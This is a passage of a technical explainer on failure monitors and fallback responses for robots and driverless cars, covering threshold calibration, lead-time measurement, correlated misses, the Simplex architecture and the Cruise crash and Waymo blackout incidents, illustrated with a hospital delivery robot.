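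However, the improved detector scored 54% with one of the two policies on a real robot, where flagging every run would have scored 73%. Rajaprakash and colleagues also don't assume that the altered runs are exchangeable with the original ones, so the formal limit on false alarms no longer applies.

If only the mix of familiar conditions changes, the hospital can reweight its old trips, an approach associated with *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Suppose 80 of the 100 recorded trips took place in quiet hours and 20 in visiting hours, and a new timetable splits trips equally between the two. The hospital should then count each visiting-hours trip 2.5 times and each quiet-hours trip 0.625 times when it calculates the threshold. This assumes that the hospital knows the new mix and that the distribution of scores within each condition has stayed the same. Reweighting cannot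 account for a condition that none of the 100 trips included.

A threshold can also adjust itself while the robot works. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a rule that changes the threshold $q$ after every check:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the check raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha$ is the target alarm rate, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and $\eta = 0.05$, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each check without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. As long as the threshold stays within bounds, the long-run alarm rate settles at 10%, whatever happens to the robot.

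The rule treats real and false alarms alike, so the threshold also adapts to faults. If a sudden fault raises every score by 2 points, the monitor gives about 40 extra alarms and then returns to its usual rate while the fault persists. If a slow fault raises the score by 0.0005 points per check, the alarm rate rises only from 10% to 11%, however large the fault eventually becomes. In Atarmla's simulation, a sudden fault of 4 standard deviations pushed the alarm rate over a recent window to 26%, while a gradual fault that grew to twice that size never pushed it above 14%.

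For the hospital robot, a slowly wearing wheel could be a fault of this kind. If the threshold adjusts faster, the monitor adapts to larger drifts instead of flagging them, but if it adjusts more slowly, false alarms last longer after a harmless change. Atarmla shows that no setting avoids both problems. The hospital could at least record the threshold and have a technician inspect the robot when the threshold has risen by an agreed amount.

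### One threshold for the whole trip, or several

Scores often rise and fall during a normal trip. Suppose the hospital robot's score averages 2 in corridors and 6 in the crowded lobby. A constant threshold must be above the lobby's normal peaks, say at 8, so a score of 5 in a corridor raises no alarm even though it is far above normal for a corridor. For this reason, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that changes over time.

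*Foresight* (2026) gives a formula for such a threshold:

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + \hat{q}\,\sigma_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score at time $t$ in successful runs, and $\sigma_t$ describes how much scores normally vary at that time. For each successful run, the program finds the largest amount by which the score exceeded $\mu_t$, in units of $\sigma_t$. It then chooses $\hat{q}$ so that only the permitted share of these runs, such as 5%, exceeded it. If $\sigma_t$ is 0.5 in the corridor and 1 in the lobby, and $\hat{q}$ is 2.5, the thresholds are 3.25 and 8.5, so the corridor score of 5 now raises an alarm.

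Because $\hat{q}$ comes from the largest excess in each run, it also accounts for repeated checks. An exact guarantee requires computing the averages and $\hat{q}$ from separate sets of runs, so the hospital needs more successful runs than it would for a constant threshold.

The main weakness of varying the threshold with time since departure is that delays can cause false alarms. If the robot waits an extra 30 seconds for the lift, it may still be in the lobby when the threshold drops to the level set for the corridor. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold because changed conditions can alter a robot's speed. The hospital could avoid much of the problem by basing the threshold on the robot's place on the route instead.

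In the FIPER tests, a similar changing threshold caught 72% of failures, 13 percentage points more than the constant one. It also raised false alarms on 16% of successful runs, 3 points more than the constant one. Alarms came at about the same point in the run with either threshold.

### Measuring lead time

A bumper switch can detect every collision, but only after the robot has hit something. A detection rate is therefore of little use for judging safety without the lead time between the alarm and the failure.

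Many papers report *detection time* instead, the point at which the first alarm sounds, as a share of the run's maximum length. This can be misleading because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes, a detector can get a low detection time by flagging very few runs or by flagging every run immediately. That paper averages only over the failures caught, while *SAFE* counts each missed failure as 100%. If a monitor catches two failures out of ten, both a tenth of the way through the run, the first method gives 10% and the second gives 82%.

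An alarm raised early in a run can still come too late. In the simulated tests of *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Agia's consistency test usually raised alarms only after the average successful run would have finished. It also took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the paper's own method. The hospital robot travels almost a metre and a half in 1.45 seconds.

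*SAFE* came closer to measuring lead time. The researchers marked the moment in each failed run when they judged that the failure had happened or that someone needed to step in, and compared the alarms with those marks. They concluded that their detector could potentially raise an alarm before the failure occurred.

The hospital should mark the last moment when the fallback would still work. If the robot is 3 seconds from meeting a bed and needs 1 second to move to the wall, that moment comes after 2 seconds. An alarm after 1 second has a lead time of 1 second, and an alarm after 2.5 seconds counts as a missed failure. The test should run on the robot's computer at normal speed because it has to include the monitor's computing time.

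Suppose two monitors have these results on the same staged failures:

| Monitor | Alarm at any time | Alarm before the last safe moment | Alarm at least 1 second before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 45% | 20% |
| B | 85% | 80% | 70% |

Monitor A has the higher detection rate, but monitor B would prevent far more harm. The hospital should also check very early alarms. An alarm that sounds three minutes before the bed enters the corridor is probably a coincidence, and the robot may have no reason to slow down by the time the bed appears.

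### Monitors that miss the same failures

Two monitors that each miss 10% of failures jointly miss only 1% if their misses are independent. If they miss exactly the same failures, they jointly miss 10%, and the second monitor adds nothing. The hospital can find out where its monitors fall in this range by running both on the same staged failures. Suppose it stages 200:

| | Monitor B catches | Monitor B misses |
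|---|---|---|
| Monitor A catches | 172 | 8 |
| Monitor A misses | 8 | 12 |

Each monitor misses 20 of the 200 failures, or 10%. If the misses were independent, both monitors would miss about 2 of the same failures, but they both miss 12, or 6%. Monitor B therefore misses 60% of the failures that monitor A misses, which are the ones where the hospital needs it most.

Monitors often miss the same failures because they use the same camera, features or training data. But even monitors with nothing in common can miss the same failures if some failures are harder to detect than others. Suppose a tenth of all failures are hard to detect, and each of two monitors misses 5% of the easy failures and 55% of the hard ones. Each monitor then misses 10% of failures overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, they both miss the same 3.25% of failures, over three times the 1% predicted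 by multiplying their overall miss rates.

A monitor can share weaknesses with the planner too. To test for this, the hospital can introduce errors one at a time, such as a late camera image, a bed missing from the list of detected objects or a door wrongly marked as open. For each error, the hospital records whether the robot chose a bad plan and whether the monitor raised an alarm. If the monitor misses 10% of all errors but 50% of those that mislead the planner, it is less reliable when the robot has chosen a bad plan, which is when an alarm is most needed. Giving the monitor a different sensor may help more than improving its score.

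The test should also use the complete system. If the planner avoids any plan that the monitor flags, the only bad plans left are those the monitor wrongly accepts. A monitor that catches 90% of bad plans in a recorded set could therefore catch very few of the bad plans the robot follows.

### A test protocol for the monitor

The most informative tests use kinds of failure that the monitor's designers never considered. Someone outside the design team should choose them and keep them secret until the test. *SAFE* did something similar by keeping some tasks out of training. Across four simulated set-ups, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored a failed run higher than a successful one 80% of the time on average for familiar tasks, but only 67% for new ones. One version of *SAFE*'s own detector dropped only from 81% to 78%. New tasks may still involve familiar kinds of failure, such as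 a missed grasp, so the hospital should also hold back some kinds of failure entirely.

The hospital needs enough trials of each kind. By the $3/n$ rule, a monitor that catches all 30 staged failures of one kind could still have a miss rate of about 10%. The test also needs to include successful trips in unfamiliar conditions.

Removing one signal at a time shows which ones the monitor depends on. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* reports that its learned scores sometimes relied on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, more than on the camera images. If removing the camera from the hospital's monitor makes no difference, the monitor probably can't detect a failure that only the camera would show. The team should reset the threshold after each removal to keep the false-alarm rate the same. Otherwise, a monitor may seem to catch more failures only because it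 raises more alarms.

Small differences may be due to chance. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran the same robot policy twice from the same 500 starting positions. 4% of the runs ended differently. They calculated that a comparison of this size could not reliably detect a change in success rate smaller than 2.6 percentage points. The hospital should therefore test the unchanged system twice before concluding that a signal matters.

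The monitor needs a new test after every update to the robot, even if nobody has changed the monitor itself. A new version of the policy can produce different features and therefore different scores, which makes the old threshold unreliable. Making the robot more reliable can also lower the share of alarms that are real. If the failure rate in the first example falls from 1 in 1,000 trips to 1 in 2,000 and the monitor's error rates stay the same, that share falls from about 4.5% to 2.3%. Recording 100 successful trips for a new threshold takes two and a half days, but repeating the staged failures takes much more work. The team should keep some of the old failures to check that earlier repairs still work. It should also add new ones, because a monitor that engineers have adjusted to pass a fixed set will tend to perform better on that set than elsewhere.

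When an alarm interrupts a trip, nobody learns whether the trip would have succeeded. If the hospital resets the threshold using only trips without an alarm, it leaves out the highest scores each time, and the threshold falls. With a 5% target and no change in conditions, the false-alarm rate would rise to about 10% after the first reset and 43% after the tenth. To avoid this, the hospital can record alarms without acting on them during some trips, with an attendant beside the robot to step in if needed.

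## What the system should do when an alarm sounds

An alarm prevents harm only if the response to it works. The response may rely on a part that has stopped working, or take longer than the time the robot has to act. It can also be dangerous, for example if the robot stops in the doorway of the only working lift.

### Responses in order of disruption

These are the hospital robot's main choices. The times are invented, for a robot travelling at 1 metre per second.

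| Response | What must still work | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Gather more information | The sensors, and a place where a short delay is harmless | 1 to 5 seconds |
| Slow to half speed | The brakes and the speed measurement | About half a second |
| Replan with a cautious model | The planner, and correct positions for the people nearby | 0.4 seconds, plus the time to follow the new plan |
| Switch to a simpler controller | That controller, its sensors, the steering and the brakes | About 1 second to reach the wall |
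| Stop | The brakes, and a place where a stationary robot is harmless | About 1 second |
| Ask a person | The network, a free porter and a safe way to wait | Several minutes |

The longer a response takes, the sooner the last safe moment comes, so the same alarm gives a slow response less lead time.

When one more observation could resolve the uncertainty, it helps to gather more information, for example by turning the camera to read a sign. Slowing down helps even when the cause of the alarm is unknown. At half speed the robot needs only a quarter of the braking distance, and a false alarm delays the robot by a few seconds.

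A cautious model might allow for anyone nearby moving at 2 metres per second. The robot would then keep enough distance from a porter pushing an empty bed, provided it has detected the bed. In a crowded lobby, the same assumption may leave the robot no path, so it freezes.

A person can solve problems that no program on the robot can, such as finding out that haematology has moved, but people are too slow for emergencies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and remote staff in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. A car travelling at 10 metres per second therefore covers 3 to 5 metres while the question and answer are in transit, and more while the person thinks. The robot needs a safe response of its own while it waits.

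Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ranked its cars' responses to faults by what still worked, according to a crash investigation it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). A car with a harmless fault finished its shift. A car with a tolerable fault in a safety system could finish its trip under stricter limits and return to the depot. A car pulled over if a fault threatened its ability to drive. If the main driving system partly failed, a backup slowed the car gradually and steered it clear of places such as junctions. If the main system failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane.

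A car with the worst faults therefore ends up in the worst place, because it would need the failed parts to reach a better one. This is a good reason to respond early. The ranking covers only faults the car can detect in its own equipment. A model that underestimates the speed of a bed is not that kind of fault, so the robot also needs a response based on its own position and speed.

### How a trusted controller takes over

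The *Simplex architecture* lets an unproven controller run for as long as a simpler, proven one could still prevent harm. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers safely on critical systems. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines its main parts, and the arrangement works like this:

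1. Engineers build a simple controller whose behaviour they can verify, such as one that only brakes.
2. They define the *admissible* states, those that break no safety limit. For a car, these might be all states in which it isn't touching anything.
3. They work out the *recoverable* states, from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on.
4. In every control cycle, a decision module checks whether the advanced controller's next command would keep the system in a recoverable state.
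5. If it would, the module passes the command on. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.
6. Once the system is safe and stable, the module can hand control back.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the switch. With speed $v$, delay $t$ and braking $a$, the distance it needs is

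$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 10 \times 0.5 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 5 + 10 = 15 \text{ metres}$$

The simple controller must take over at least 15 metres before the obstacle. At 12 metres the car is still in an admissible state, since it hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer recover. Even with the brakes fully on, it would hit the obstacle at about 5.5 metres per second.

The decision module also has to allow for the time between its checks. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel 1 metre in between, so the module should switch at 16 metres.

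The right switching distance depends on how hard the car can brake. If a wet road halves the braking, the car needs 25 metres to stop, and switching at 15 metres leads to a collision at about 7 metres per second. The engineers could use 25 metres in all weather, but on a dry road the simple controller would then often interrupt a planner that was about to steer around the obstacle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this trade-off. Rules worked out in advance take little computation but can be overcautious, while calculating during use whether the system could still recover takes more computing time.

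Moving people make recovery harder to guarantee. With the same half-second delay, the hospital robot needs 1.5 seconds and 1 metre to stop. A bed coming the other way at 2 metres per second covers 3 metres in that time, so the two must be at least 4 metres apart when the robot starts to respond. The bed is still moving after the robot stops, so stopping keeps the robot safe only if the porter stops too. The simple controller should therefore probably move the robot to the wall.

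### What the trusted controller depends on

The simple controller doesn't need to be able to do the robot's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, since the learned controller proposes actions but can carry them out only while the safety check allows it. The hospital robot's simple controller might only be able to creep to the nearest wall and wait.

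This also makes updates less risky. A new version of the planner can behave unexpectedly, but the proof that the simple controller can recover doesn't depend on the planner. *S3A* (2012) notes that the architecture supports safe upgrades of the complex controller, and lists pacemakers, avionics and a fleet of remote-controlled cars among its uses. The protection covers only the limits the engineers defined, so it wouldn't stop a robot from taking a sample to the wrong laboratory if the robot stayed within the admissible states.

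*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the planner, one crash can stop all three. *S3A* describes a version that puts the simple controller and the decision module on a separate chip.

Like a monitor, the decision module can share the planner's blind spots if both get their list of obstacles from the same camera program. For this reason, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends backups that use different methods or sensors. A laser scanner can measure the distance to a bed without recognising it, although it may miss a glass door.

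### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the published findings into a single timeline.

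| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software wrongly identified a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | The car began to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spun because the trapped pedestrian was resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected while the car was still moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggered a stop |
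| 8.8 | The car came to rest, about 6 metres further on |

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software based its response on the estimated location of the impact. Just before the collision, the laser sensors the collision system relied on could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her at the side of the car. For a side impact, it called for pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, it didn't treat the spot as a stopping place.

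The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*, meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, it need not be the option with the least risk. Here, the vehicle did the additional harm while moving to a supposedly safer place, and staying where it was would have been much better. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

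Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision. The wait need not have been long here, since staff connected within five seconds, but the car had moved off after a twentieth of a second. He also argues that a car should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone who might be underneath. He suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis for blocking traffic in earlier incidents may have encouraged designers to clear the road quickly.

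The car never detected the person it was dragging. A simple comparison of how far its wheels had turned made it stop. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres, so a monitor that cannot detect pedestrians can still limit harm to them.

Reaching a person also didn't guarantee a good response. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, although remote staff had seen the collision. A bystander made the call. A procedure for asking people for help therefore has to include what they should do next. Cruise later recalled 950 cars and updated their software.

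According to Exponent's summary, the car may not have been able to avoid hitting her even if it had reacted to the first collision. But Koopman, citing Exponent's detailed analysis, says that braking as soon as she entered the car's lane would have prevented contact.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars caused the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when they blocked streets while waiting for remote staff to respond. A substation fire had cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars were designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before crossing, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its service was much smaller.

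According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the company detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon, and its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

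At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that Waymo logged as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases. Waymo notes that the total may include stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars in the city between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended the service, but ending new trips did little for cars already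 stuck in the road, and most reports came after the suspension, between 6 and 8 pm.

On its own terms, each car behaved cautiously, and most crossings went well. The weak point was a fallback that all the cars shared.

### Why a small team can't absorb a surge

A fallback to human operators can fail quickly when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once an hour, and each request takes an operator one minute. The company needs about 17 operators to handle those 1,000 minutes of work each hour. If a blackout makes every car request help six times as often, the company needs 100 operators.

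Even on an ordinary day, 17 operators would be too few, because they would have almost no spare capacity when several requests arrived together. If requests come at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of nearly three minutes with 17 operators and about six seconds with 20.

Suppose that during the blackout each car drives for ten minutes on average before it sends a request, then stays stopped until an operator answers. At first the fleet sends 100 requests a minute, but 17 operators can answer only 17. After ten minutes, about half the cars have stopped. The queue levels off when about 170 cars are still driving, because those cars send 17 requests a minute, as many as the operators can answer. The other 830 cars are stopped, and each waits about 48 minutes for an answer.

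Waymo's real backlog was much milder, but its capacity for human help is limited too. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. If each request took one minute, they could handle at most 1.4 requests per car per hour. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars, so six requests per car per hour from that city alone would exceed the whole team's capacity.

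A company that plans for the average number of requests assumes that cars need help independently. A blackout, a flood or a bad software update affects many cars at once, so their alarms arrive together. The same event may also weaken the fallback, for example by cutting the connection between cars and operators, which adding operators can't fix. In *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, a Waymo spokesperson attributes some of the delay to the outage's effect on local connectivity.

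### What Waymo changed and what its critics want

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, and a Waymo product manager told a city hearing that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologised at the hearing and said it had introduced a form of triage for operational problems.

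Marking the region is probably the most useful change, because one decision replaces thousands of requests. But it also removes a check. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the blackout, and a car that no longer sends a request has to recognise an officer's signals by itself. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo's cars have had trouble with this, and that it was one reason for a recall in November 2026.

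The new alert could also come earlier. By the time requests surge, the queue is already forming. A count of dark signals would have given Waymo more lead time on 20 December, though it might also raise alarms during smaller outages that the cars could handle.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked more like an "operational management failure" than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road safety regulator, disagreed that it was unusual, since California often loses power. Her point is a strong objection to Waymo's description of the event as a novel challenge, although Waymo's cars had coped with smaller outages before.

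In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that pausing in a live traffic lane shouldn't count as a minimal risk condition. He also speculates that poor sorting of requests could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff freed them mattered. Smith wants companies to plan for the whole fleet, including lost communications and overwhelmed staff.

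San Francisco's agencies want regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Outsiders can't check whether a company has enough staff because they don't know how often its cars send requests for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose this. It also describes a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote operator and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, although Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice.

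Even waiting needs a time limit. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports a later incident in which cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. In November 2026, flooded streets in San Francisco trapped several cars, and Waymo paused its service there, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* adds that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. Although this didn't keep the streets clear, having fewer cars on the road limits how many can get stuck or request help.

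A hospital could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a fire alarm closes every fire door while its 20 robots are all carrying samples. Each robot stops and calls the one porter on duty, who needs 5 minutes to collect and deliver its samples. Clearing the queue takes 100 minutes, so if the samples keep for an hour, only 12 of the 20 loads arrive in time. If eight of the loads keep for four hours, the porter can save all 20 by delivering the other 12 first, but only if the robots report when their samples will spoil.
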